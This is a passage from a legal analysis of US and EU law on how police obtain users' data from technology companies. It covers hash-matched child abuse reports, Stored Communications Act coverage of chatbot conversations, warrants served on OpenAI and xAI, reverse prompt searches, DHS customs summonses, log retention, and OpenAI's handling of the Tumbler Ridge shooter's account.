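In *State of Wisconsin v. Andreas W. Rauch Sharak*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court followed *Skinner* and considered all the circumstances to decide how far the government took part in the search. Google scanned the files on its own, and police became involved only after Google sent its report. The company also had a business reason to keep abuse images off its service, since the images would drive away other users.

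Rauch Sharak replied that NCMEC had taken part by giving Google a list of known images. The court thought that supplying a tool for recognising contraband was too remote from the search, and noted that Google had not used NCMEC's list during the period at issue in an earlier case. Rauch Sharak also relied on section 230 of the Communications Act, which protects online companies from liability when they remove objectionable material in good faith. The court answered that this immunity covers much more than abuse images and does not reward a company for scanning.

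His better argument was that these laws together encourage scanning. The court accepted that they may, but distinguished them from the rules in *Skinner*, under which workers had to take the tests or lose their jobs. That difference is real, but the court also had little evidence before it. Rauch Sharak had the burden of proof, and the trial court had ruled without a hearing. A defendant who could show that officials had pressed a company to start scanning, or had chosen what it looked for, would have a much stronger case.

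Other courts have reached the same result "seemingly without exception," according to the Wisconsin justices, who cited seven federal appeals courts and the supreme courts of Minnesota and Vermont. Most of the federal decisions relied on the provision under which section 2258A does not require scanning.

After *Chatrie*, a defendant could challenge the report instead of the scan, by arguing that section 2258A is a permanent demand for users' private files. The government would probably answer that the statute lets the provider decide what to include in a report, so a company that attaches the suspicious file does so by choice. That answer would be weaker if Congress dictated what each report must contain.

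### NCMEC as part of the government

The provider is private, but the organisation that receives its report may be governmental. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter checked an email with four images attached and matched one of them to a known illegal image. AOL sent the email and all its attachments to NCMEC, where an analyst opened the email and looked at all four images.

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or, alternatively, a government agent. Judge Neil Gorsuch, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that Congress had given NCMEC duties it gave no one else and had authorized it to receive images that ordinary people commit a crime by knowingly possessing. The court also held that NCMEC had carried out its own search, because its analyst went further than AOL, whose software had identified one attachment and whose staff had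 not opened the email.

Ackerman still lost. After the case returned to the trial court, judges admitted the evidence because NCMEC had acted in good faith.

The Tenth Circuit has since joined the courts that treat providers as private actors. A company there may scan an email without constitutional limit, but NCMEC is subject to the Fourth Amendment when it opens anything the company did not. In Gasper's case, NCMEC avoided this problem by comparing hash values without opening the video.

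### Opening a file that nobody has viewed

If an employee has already viewed a file, an officer may view it too without a warrant. This is an ordinary application of *Jacobsen*, the parcel case, and Rauch Sharak did not dispute it. Courts disagree about whether the same rule applies when only software has examined the file.

Defendants compare their position to *Walter v. United States* (1980). Packages of boxed films had gone to the wrong company, whose employees saw suggestive drawings and explicit descriptions on the boxes. One employee held a film up to the light but could not make out the pictures. FBI agents later watched the films on a projector without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled against the government, and its lead opinion treated the FBI's viewing as a new search because, until then, people could only infer what was on the films. Defendants argue that a hash match, like a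 label on one of those boxes, gives good reason to suspect what a file contains without anyone having looked inside.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, accepted that view in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google had matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to images that its employees had seen before, and reported them without anyone opening his copies. From the match, police knew only which general category of abuse image the attachments belonged to. An officer then opened them, saw exactly what they showed, and described them in his application for a warrant. The court also reasoned that an employee did not search Wilson's email by viewing an image in another person's account. It ruled that the evidence should have been excluded and overturned his federal conviction. A California appeals court had already taken the opposite view of the same four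 files and upheld his state convictions.

In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that police need a warrant, but it upheld Ryan Maher's conviction because the officers had acted in good faith. The Fourth Circuit joined them in March 2026 in *United States v. Lowers*. It held that local police in Virginia had violated the Fourth Amendment by accessing certain files that a private company had forwarded, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Law Week March 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026).

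The Fifth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), a case about files that Microsoft's service had flagged. It reasoned that Microsoft's scan had already destroyed any expectation of privacy in the files' hash values, and that opening the files merely confirmed what the company had suspected. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), which is unrelated to the 1976 case about bank records, the Sixth Circuit concluded that Google's scan had made it virtually certain that a detective would find nothing more than the scan had. The court observed that a person who glances at a picture may misremember it, so it would be strange to give police less freedom after a more accurate check by software. Both courts allowed the evidence and upheld the convictions.

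### How Wisconsin's justices divided over Gasper

The trial judge in Gasper's case had suppressed all the evidence because nobody at Snapchat had watched the video and because MD5, a common type of hash, can produce the same value for two different files. The second reason rested on a mistake, since the detective had testified that PhotoDNA does not use MD5. The detective had also testified that no file he received with a PhotoDNA match had ever turned out to be innocent.

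In January 2026, five of the seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court sided with the Fifth and Sixth Circuits, holding that the private search doctrine does not require a human to have done the first search. The majority asked whether there was a "virtual certainty" that officers would find nothing else of significance. Snapchat had sent a single video, Gasper did not claim that it contained anything except abuse material, and the officers looked at nothing else in his account. The majority thought it incongruous that someone could lose his privacy in a video but keep it in the video's details. It added that looking at a tip before acting on it lets police decide whether it deserves a fuller investigation.

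Justice Crawford, joined in part by Justice Dallet, disagreed, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). She reasoned that Snapchat's software had given only a tentative yes-or-no answer about whether the file might be abuse material, and that watching the video was different from repeating that scan. She compared the report to a reliable tip about drugs in a house, which may justify a warrant but does not let police walk in to check.

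The majority argues convincingly that the video was unlikely to contain a surprise, but less convincingly that what the officers learned was insignificant, because the detective watched the video to find out what it showed and then relied on it to get a warrant. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asks the U.S. Supreme Court to review Gasper's case, Riedel and Owens emphasise that the warrant application described the scene. The majority also praised PhotoDNA for its "pixel-by-pixel analysis," although the detective had described a program that looks for similarity between pieces of files. The majority's confidence was based partly on *Miller*, which had discussed hash values that capture every pixel.

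A warrant requirement might not burden the police much. In *United States v. Johnsen*, a federal appeals court held in May 2026 that a hash match can support probable cause even if officers have not viewed the files. The court reasoned that requiring officers to look first would demand certainty, when the law requires only a fair probability (quoted in Devin's Digest, 2026). If a match can justify a warrant to search a home, it should also justify a warrant to open one video. Justice Ziegler, who wrote the *Gasper* majority opinion, reached the opposite conclusion in a separate opinion. She reasoned that the report alone probably justified searching Gasper's home, so it was reasonable for police to take the less intrusive step of checking the video first. She also warned that making company staff view every file would cause needless trauma. Her first point supports checking the video before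 searching a home, but it doesn't explain why police should be able to check it without a warrant.

The disagreement did not affect whether prosecutors could use the files on Gasper's phone. Dallet thought the police had needed a warrant but excused them because they had acted in good faith. Crawford would have excluded the Snapchat video but allowed the phone's contents, because the hash match and the internet provider's records justified the later warrant even without the video. All seven justices therefore refused to restore the trial judge's order. Gasper had not yet stood trial, and he could still challenge the administrative subpoena, the warrant for his phone and the use of his statements to police.

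The good-faith exception should help the police less as time passes. When officers opened Maher's file, no binding decision required them to get a warrant. Officers in New York and Virginia now have such decisions and could hardly claim not to know the rule. In Wisconsin, state courts must follow *Gasper*, so officers there can rely on it even if a higher court later rejects it. Until the Supreme Court intervenes, whether police need a warrant to open a file that no company employee has viewed will depend on where they investigate. A company can avoid the issue by having an employee view the file first.

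### Terms of service as consent

Prosecutors can also defend a warrantless viewing by arguing that the user agreed to it. In its terms, Snapchat prohibited abuse material and told users that it scanned for it and would report it to NCMEC and the police. Wisconsin's intermediate appeals court relied on those terms to hold that Gasper had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the video. The Wisconsin State Public Defender notes that large technology companies were among those who filed briefs objecting to this reading. The state Supreme Court vacated the ruling and did not decide the question.

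A similar argument succeeded in *United States v. Blocker*. Adam Blocker was serving ten years for child pornography offences that police had discovered through files in his account with Dropbox, an online storage company. Dropbox's terms allowed it to review stored data to check that customers were using the service lawfully. The trial judge treated Blocker's acceptance of the terms as voluntary consent, which removes the need for a warrant or probable cause even for a police search. Blocker replied that people accept such terms because they want the service, and that the terms were not clear enough to permit a search in which a public body such as NCMEC had an interest.

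The Seventh Circuit (2026), which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled against him on 5 May. It acknowledged that three other appeals courts appeared to have accepted arguments like his: the Fourth in *Lowers*, the Second in *Maher* and the Sixth in *Warshak*, the email case. The Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Blocker* (2026) summarises the ruling as resting on both Dropbox's terms and the rule that private searches fall outside the Fourth Amendment.

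In *Lowers*, the Fourth Circuit had already given the main reply to the consent argument, which is that a user who expects Google to look at his files does not therefore expect the government to. The Supreme Court drew a similar line for hotels in *Stoner v. California* (1964). A guest accepts that cleaners will enter the room, but the desk clerk cannot let the police in on the guest's behalf. In *Warshak*, however, the Sixth Circuit did not rule out that a sufficiently sweeping agreement could end a customer's expectation of privacy.

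*Chatrie* came out less than two months after *Blocker* and makes *Blocker* harder to defend, because Google's warnings to its users did not defeat Chatrie's claim. In October 2026, Blocker's lawyers asked the Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues, 2026) to decide whether terms that let a provider review and disclose files also authorise the government to search them without a warrant. As a fallback, they asked it to send the case back for reconsideration in light of *Chatrie*.

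The government can reply that *Chatrie* concerned expectations of privacy and that consent is a separate doctrine. It is, but *Chatrie* would protect little if clicking "agree" were enough to establish consent. Nearly every online service reserves a right to examine what its customers store, so companies could remove their customers' protection by changing a standard form. The consent argument would be stronger if the terms said plainly that police could open flagged files without a warrant and customers had a real opportunity to refuse.

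Gasper's petition asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide both the effect of uploading a file to a company and whether police may open a file that no person has viewed. Wisconsin first chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to. Kaul and colleagues then conceded that courts conflict on the second question. They argued that the Court had no jurisdiction because Gasper had not been convicted, and that a victory would not help him because the files on his phone would remain in evidence. The docket, *Michael Joseph Gasper, Petitioner v. Wisconsin* (2026), shows that the justices were to consider the petition at their conference on 28 September. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 5 October sent seven cases back to lower courts for reconsideration, but not Gasper's, so the Wisconsin ruling remained in force.

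### Known images and new ones

Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints from images that people have already viewed and judged illegal, so it finds only copies of those images. To find new images, companies use AI classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to estimate how likely it is that an unfamiliar file belongs to the same category. If a classifier flags a new photograph and no employee checks it, the officer who opens it may be the first person other than the user to see it.

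The "virtual certainty" test is much harder to meet in that situation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court adopted another court's explanation of the test, under which there must be no more than a "remote or highly unlikely possibility" that officers will uncover something significant beyond the private search. Whether a classifier's match meets that standard depends on how often the classifier is wrong and how rare illegal files are among those it scans.

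Suppose a company scans a billion photographs, of which 10,000 are illegal, with a classifier that catches 95% of the illegal ones and wrongly flags one lawful photograph in every thousand. It will flag 9,500 illegal photographs and about a million lawful ones, so fewer than 1% of its reports will be correct. If it wrongly flags only one lawful photograph in 100,000, it will still produce about 10,000 false reports, slightly more than half the total. The company can reduce the share of false reports by reporting only the files that the classifier scores highest, but it will then miss more of the illegal ones. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever software looks for something very rare.

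Wrongly flagged files are also likely to be private, because innocent pictures that resemble abuse are often family photographs. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infected groin at a nurse's request, so that a doctor could examine it remotely. Google's software flagged the photographs, and staff who reviewed them did not catch the mistake. The company reported the father, and police obtained warrants for his Google account and internet records before concluding he had committed no crime.

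Both sides of a future dispute about classifiers could cite *Gasper*. The majority doubted that a scanning program's unreliability would matter, since the doctrine depends on what the company searched. If courts took that remark literally, police could open any file that a company's software had examined, however poor the software was. But the majority also accepted in a footnote, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender points out, that challenges to a program's reliability may affect whether there was virtual certainty. The footnote fits *Jacobsen* better, because a company that has only guessed at what a file contains has revealed very little of it.

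A chatbot conversation is nearly always new text, so hash matching can identify it only if someone pastes in a known document or uploads a known image. An AI company that searches for dangerous conversations must therefore rely on a classifier, with or without staff who read what it flags. If a reviewer has read a conversation before the company reports it, police do not need the hash-matching cases. If nobody has read it, police would need a court to extend *Miller* from hash matching, whose reliability the defendant had not challenged, to a classifier that may be wrong about most of what it flags.

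## Warrants for chatbot conversations held by OpenAI and xAI

Police can demand a chatbot conversation from an AI company without waiting for the company to report it. Since September 2025, federal agents have obtained warrants for user records held by OpenAI and by xAI, which runs the chatbot Grok. Because the agents had warrants, no judge had to decide whether warrants were required. If they are not, an agency could obtain years of someone's conversations with only a subpoena.

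### An account known only by its prompts

Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, wanted to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. People reach such sites through software that hides their location, and agents knew the administrator only by a username. He told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers, which had nothing to do with the crimes. In one prompt, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

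In September 2025, a federal court in Maine issued a warrant for the account behind those prompts. According to the Congressional Research Service, the warrant identified the user by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, its approximate date of 18 April, and ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI had to disclose the user's names, account credentials, session histories, internet addresses and other identifying information for that month. Forbes, which broke the story in October, reported that agents also sought details of the user's other conversations. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) names the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner* and describes the warrant as the first known federal warrant seeking user data from OpenAI.

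The warrant identified the account by a prompt instead of a user's name, but it was narrow. Pfefferkorn (2025) points out in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that it covered only an account that had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy responses. A chatbot rarely writes the same long answer twice, so the responses identified the account better than the prompt did. Agents also had ample evidence linking that user to the sites. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet.

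In the xAI case, the FBI already knew whose conversations it wanted. It accuses Simon Tuck of harassing and threatening the husband of a woman he exercised with. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* reports that agents obtained a warrant in January 2026 and received prompts that generated about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the wife. The FBI also alleges that Tuck used Grok to write a complaint about the husband to his employer.

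In their published policies, OpenAI promises to disclose the content of conversations only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent", whereas xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, the source of both quotations, finds xAI's wording more ambiguous. Either company can change its policy at any time.

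Government requests for OpenAI user data are growing quickly from a small base. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024 and reported 309 for the second half of 2025. The figures on its *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026 add up to 794.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
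| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

OpenAI does not grant all of these requests. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests, 146 of the 224 non-content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. The company also made 126,597 child abuse reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request.

### Whether the Stored Communications Act covers a chatbot

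The SCA applies to two kinds of provider, which Congress defined based on the computing of 1986. An electronic communication service, such as email, lets users send or receive communications. A remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services", like those businesses once bought from mainframe owners. A chatbot has features of both, because the user exchanges messages with it and a computer produces each reply by processing what the user sent.

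If an AI company is neither kind of provider, the Act does not require the government to use particular legal demands to get users' data, and it does not stop the company from volunteering their conversations to the police.

Prompts are difficult to classify under the Stored Communications Act because no human receives them. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) argue from the Act's legislative history that a prompt is still the content of a communication, because the term does not require a second person. They also maintain that AI companies are at least remote computing services. Stephanie Pell is a former federal prosecutor, and Richard Salgado ran Google's responses to law enforcement for 13 years.

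Pfefferkorn argues from two decades of cases about websites. When someone visits a website, their browser exchanges data with a server, with no person at the other end, and courts have readily called those exchanges electronic communications. Judges have disagreed more about what counts as content, but some have included search queries and the information people type into online forms. A prompt is very similar to a search query, and Pfefferkorn thinks the chatbot's answer is plainly content too.

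She also takes the Maine warrant as a sign that the government agrees. The agent who applied for it cited the SCA's provisions on compelled disclosure, including those for both kinds of provider. But she admits that he may have copied the wording from a standard application for emails.

Even if the SCA covers a chatbot, its text requires a warrant only for content that an electronic communication service has held in electronic storage for 180 days or less. Pfefferkorn concludes that the SCA means "get a warrant", but that conclusion also depends on the Fourth Amendment when the chats are older or the company is only a remote computing service. Pell and Salgado want Congress to require a warrant for all content, regardless of its age or the type of service that holds it.

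A California case poses a more serious threat to the protection of the Stored Communications Act. Adrian Pina, charged with murdering his brother, sought the brother's social media messages for his defence. Snap and Meta refused, citing the Act. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal ruled that the Act did not cover the companies because they could access and use their customers' information for their own business. The Act's text gives this view some support, since it protects content at a remote computing service only if the provider holds it solely to supply storage or processing and has no authority to access it for other services.

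AI companies make considerable use of what their customers write. OpenAI, for instance, trains models on consumer conversations unless the user opts out. Under the California court's reasoning, the SCA might not protect a free ChatGPT account, but it would still protect a business account whose contract forbids training. Safety monitoring could also remove the protection, because a company that reads conversations to enforce its usage policy does more than store and process them for the customer.

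Pell and Salgado (2024) responded in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* that the ruling upset decades of settled understanding. The digital rights group EFF urged the California Supreme Court to overturn it, arguing that the Act protects users even though providers can access their messages. The Act's exceptions support EFF. One lets a provider disclose content to protect its own rights or property, and Congress would hardly have needed it if examining messages for such purposes took a provider outside the Act. EFF's reading makes better sense of the statute as a whole, but the words "storage or computer processing" are a poor fit for a company that trains on its customers' chats. Lawyers on a 2026 panel, summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, thought many chatbots probably qualified as both kinds of provider but acknowledged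 that a court could decide otherwise because the definitions are outdated.

### Warshak, Chatrie and the Fourth Amendment

If the SCA did not apply, users would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment. The closest ruling on message content is *United States v. Warshak* (2010). Federal investigators suspected Steven Warshak of defrauding customers of his herbal supplement business. They used a subpoena and then an SCA court order to obtain about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider, and did not tell him for more than a year.

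The Sixth Circuit held that investigators had needed a warrant to obtain the emails. It compared email to letters and telephone calls, which the Fourth Amendment protects even though postal workers could open an envelope and an operator could listen in. For the same reason, it did not think customers lost their privacy because the provider had a right to look at emails in some circumstances. The decision binds only courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Ohm's *Electronic Surveillance Law and the Intra-Agency Separation of Powers* observed after the ruling that police elsewhere could go on requesting email without a warrant. Large providers have since made that difficult by insisting on one.

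The *Warshak* court also explained why *Miller*, the 1976 case on bank records, did not apply. One reason was that a bank uses its customer's information itself, whereas an internet provider merely passes an email on to someone else. This reason does not help chatbot users, because OpenAI answers a prompt with its own model rather than passing it on to another person. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the company is the recipient, as the bank was.

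*Chatrie* largely removes that difficulty, because it protected location records even though Google was their final recipient and used them for advertising. A chat history is at least as much the user's own as those records were, since users can reread, continue and delete it. It can also reveal things that no location record would, such as a question about a symptom before the person has seen a doctor.

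Damien Diggs, a former US Attorney quoted by Winston & Strawn, expected law enforcement to argue that people have no privacy in chats that companies use for training. The lawyers on the Perkins Coie panel saw a further risk when a chatbot sends a user's data through plug-ins or other companies' AI agents, because several businesses may then have access to it. After *Chatrie*, neither argument should defeat a privacy claim over an ordinary stored conversation, although the second could succeed for data that users knowingly send to many recipients.

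In May 2026, before the *Chatrie* decision, the Congressional Research Service found no federal ruling on whether chatbot histories are private under the Fourth Amendment. A court that follows *Chatrie* will very probably hold that they are. That holding would also help defendants more than a ruling under the Stored Communications Act (SCA), because the court could then suppress the evidence.

### Searching for everyone who typed a prompt

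The Maine warrant covered one account. In a reverse prompt search, investigators would ask an AI company to identify every user who had typed certain words. Pfefferkorn infers that OpenAI could run such a search, because a company that can find the account behind a prompt can presumably list every account that used that prompt.

Police already make similar demands of search engines. After an arson attack, they may ask Google who searched for the address of the house in the days before the fire. In Pfefferkorn's example, the results could include the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering a pizza. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* cites *People v. Seymour* (2023), in which the Colorado Supreme Court reviewed a search of this kind, made after a fire in Denver that killed five people. The court found that the defendant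 had a protected interest in his search history and assumed that the warrant lacked probable cause specific to him, but it admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. In December 2025, the lead opinion in a Pennsylvania Supreme Court case, *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, found no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches. That opinion relied on the third-party doctrine and has been much harder to defend since *Chatrie*.

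A reverse prompt search begins without a suspect and covers the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. Like a geofence warrant, it therefore resembles the general warrants that let the Crown's officers search any house they chose. The words of a prompt may also prove little, since a poisoner, a crime novelist and the owner of a sick dog might all ask how much antifreeze is fatal.

The government would probably reply that a warrant must describe the place to search and the things to seize but need not name a suspect. It could add that software does the searching and police learn only about the accounts that match. Justice Gorsuch's view in *Chatrie* that the search begins inside the company rebuts the second argument, but the majority did not adopt it. The government's reply is persuasive when police search for a long, distinctive text that only one person is likely to have written,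 as in Maine, but much weaker when they search for a common question, because most of the people the company names will be innocent.

AI companies could also search conversations by meaning, which makes the problem worse than it is for keywords. They already enforce their usage policies with classifiers that recognise a topic however the user phrases it. Investigators could ask a company to identify everyone who had discussed making explosives, or everyone who had asked how to obtain an abortion. The warrant would then cover whoever the company's software flagged, and a judge could hardly say in advance who that would be.

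Ohm (2026), in *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act*, argues that reverse searches probably violate the Fourth Amendment and that the Act probably does not authorise them. The Act's wording gives some support to the second claim. It lets the government compel records about "a subscriber to or customer of" a service, which seems to mean someone investigators have already identified. The government could answer that the singular in federal statutes normally includes the plural, and that judges have approved geofence warrants under the Act for years. If Ohm is right about the Act, a judge could refuse a reverse prompt warrant without deciding the constitutional question.

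Ohm proposes that Congress ban reverse searches except for the kinds it specifically permits, which at first would be only geofence warrants. Police would have to show that the search was necessary and concerned a serious crime, and the law would cap the number of people a company could identify. Reverse prompt searches would therefore remain illegal until Congress chose to allow them.

For now, the companies are an important check. OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", so a demand for everyone who typed a certain phrase would not qualify. Pfefferkorn warns that after Google started complying with geofence warrants, they came to make up more than a quarter of all warrants it received in the United States.

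### Account records sought under a customs law

An agency that cannot get a warrant for someone's conversations may still be able to identify them. The SCA lets the government obtain basic subscriber records with an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues itself, if a federal or state statute authorises the subpoena. Since 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has repeatedly relied for this authority on section 1509 of title 19 of the United States Code, a law for investigating customs duties and illegal imports.

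On 4 February 2026, DHS sent Google a section 1509 summons about a Canadian who had criticised President Trump and immigration officers under a pseudonym. DHS demanded "all records" about his account, any location information and all available activity logs for the previous five months. Google told him five days later and gave him two weeks to object. His lawyers state in ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that he had not entered the United States since 2015 and had not imported or exported anything in the period covered. They argue that section 1509 covers only records that importers and exporters must keep, or records that DHS has probable cause to connect with prohibited imports. They also argue that the SCA does not let an agency obtain location data or activity logs with an administrative subpoena.

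Google had not complied when he sued in May. According to *Doe v. Mullin* (Gil, 2026), a case summary that includes the docket, the court had not ruled on the summons by mid-November. The judge has set a conference for 19 January 2027.

Another case suggests how much depends on the company that receives the summons. Prosecutors in Minnesota charged Georgia Fort, a journalist, over a protest at a church. She says she attended only to report on it. In February 2026 a magistrate judge refused a warrant for information from her YouTube account for lack of probable cause. In March he declined to approve a second application until prosecutors had told her about it, because federal law restricts searches for journalists' material, and prosecutors withdrew the application. In April, DHS issued section 1509 summonses to Google and the phone company T-Mobile without telling her, according to *Defendant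 Georgia Ellyse Fort's Expedited Motion for Return or Impoundment* (2026).

Google refused, citing the SCA and saying it had too little information to conclude that the demand concerned prohibited imports. T-Mobile handed over six months of logs showing more than 10,000 calls and texts, which probably included contacts with confidential sources. Fort's lawyers discovered this only when prosecutors disclosed their evidence in July. The government denied wrongdoing but agreed not to look at the logs while the court considered her request to have them returned or locked away. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker found that one of the summonses to YouTube also covered five other news-related accounts, including those of Megyn Kelly and the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel*.

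Administrative subpoenas are not self-enforcing, so a company may refuse one without penalty until a court orders it to comply, as ACLU's *Department of Homeland Security Withdraws Subpoena Targeting Man Who Criticized Them* explains. DHS has often avoided a ruling by withdrawing a demand once someone challenged it. After both sides had argued the case, it withdrew two summonses to Meta about accounts that monitored immigration officers in Pennsylvania (*Stipulation of Dismissal*, 2026). It also dropped a subpoena to Google about a man who had emailed a DHS lawyer to urge mercy for an Afghan asylum seeker. In ACLU's *Notice of Dismissal* (2026), his lawyers say DHS issued the subpoena about four hours after he sent the email, and that agents later questioned him at home about his opinions.

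Withdrawing a summons helps the person who objects, but the agency can still send the same demand about someone else. In September 2026, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) asked the DHS inspector general to count how many such summonses had nothing to do with customs. The inspector general had already found improper use of section 1509 in 2017, after the agency tried to identify an anonymous critic on Twitter. EFF (2026) has sued to obtain the department's internal guidance on using the law in this way.

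An AI company could receive the same kind of summons. If the SCA covers the company and a statute authorises the demand, an agency could obtain basic subscriber records, but not what the user typed. If the SCA does not cover the company, the agency could demand the conversations too. The company or the user would then have to resist on Fourth Amendment grounds, which the user could not do unless someone had told them about the summons.

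### Keeping logs and deleting them

A company cannot hand over a conversation it has already erased, even under a warrant or subpoena. Pfefferkorn sums up the risk of keeping data as "if you keep it, they will come". Google ended most geofence searches by moving location records to users' phones. AI companies cannot fully copy this approach because their largest models process prompts on the companies' own servers, but they can choose how long to store those prompts afterwards.

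An agency may ask a provider to preserve a user's data for 90 days while it seeks a warrant or other legal demand, according to Anthropic's report on government requests. No judge has to approve the request. In *Warshak*, agents used such a request to make the provider keep copies of emails that Warshak had yet to send or receive. Judge Damon Keith objected in a separate opinion that the government had found a way to monitor Warshak's correspondence without meeting the stricter rules for wiretaps.

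A much larger order came from a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for training on their articles, and suspected that some users were getting ChatGPT to reproduce the articles and then deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. The order covered users of the free and standard paid versions of ChatGPT, and software developers without an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing, but not users of ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities.

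One user tried to intervene, calling the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected the comparison because a private company was holding the data for a lawsuit and the courts are not a law enforcement agency. She was right about the Fourth Amendment, because no official had obtained anyone's chats. But the order preserved millions of conversations after users had deleted them, and police with a valid warrant could have demanded some of them, even though that was not why they were kept.

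OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement Wang approved in October. The company still had to retain what it had already saved and keep preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In November, Wang ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026, reasoning in part that users had voluntarily submitted their conversations to OpenAI. Prosecutors make the same argument when they invoke the third-party doctrine.

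AI safety gives companies a different reason to keep logs. Someone who uses a model to develop malware may spread the work over months and several accounts, so no single conversation looks alarming. If the company deletes everything after 30 days, its investigators may never see the pattern, and they cannot check whether a newly discovered fault in a model affected earlier users. But police and litigants can also use retained logs to reconstruct the private lives of other users.

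Companies can reduce this conflict by keeping suspicious conversations longer than others. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to erase deleted chats within 30 days but keep conversations that its systems had flagged for up to two years. This protects most users, provided the systems do not flag too many innocent users. Storing only a hash of each prompt would protect users less than it seems, because a company that linked each hash to an account could still find whoever had typed an exact text, as the Maine warrant required.

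### The European rule on retention

The US Constitution places few limits on statutes that require companies to keep records, as *Miller* showed for banks. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such a requirement interferes with privacy even if no official ever looks at the data.

The leading case, *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), arose because a Swedish telephone company stopped keeping its customers' data after the EU's Court of Justice struck down a European law that had required it. Sweden ordered the company to resume. The Court held that a country may not make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, although it may require targeted retention to fight serious crime. Traffic data shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court also rejected a British rule that made telecoms companies pass such data in bulk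 to the intelligence agencies, even though the rule's purpose was national security.

*La Quadrature du Net* (2020), decided on the same day, added exceptions. A government facing a serious and genuine threat to national security may order general retention for a limited time, subject to review by a court or an independent body. Governments may also require companies to keep everyone's internet addresses for a limited period to combat serious crime. In a 2024 case brought by the same French campaign group, the Court allowed the retention of internet addresses to pursue lesser offences such as online copyright infringement, if companies store them in a way that prevents anyone from drawing detailed conclusions about people's private lives.

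These cases concern duties that governments impose. When an AI company decides how long to keep chats, EU data protection law applies instead, and requires the company to keep personal data no longer than necessary for its purpose. The Court has not considered chatbots, and the telecoms rules behind most of these rulings may not cover them. But prompts reveal far more than traffic data, so a law that made AI companies keep every user's conversations for investigators would be very hard to justify under the Charter. A law that covered only flagged accounts, for a fixed period, would be easier to justify. In the United States, a court would probably not consider users' Fourth Amendment rights under either kind of law until an official asked for the logs.

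## OpenAI's reports to police and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violating its usage policy. Its staff considered telling the police but decided against it. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Canadian officials have since pressed OpenAI to report more of its users. American law mostly lets a company choose whether to report a dangerous conversation. The more the government does to influence that choice, the greater the risk that a court will exclude the resulting evidence.

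### What OpenAI has admitted and what others allege

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm representing the plaintiffs, quotes that threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others."

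Eight months later, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 people were injured. OpenAI discovered only after her name became public that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting banned users had missed. It then gave that account to the police.

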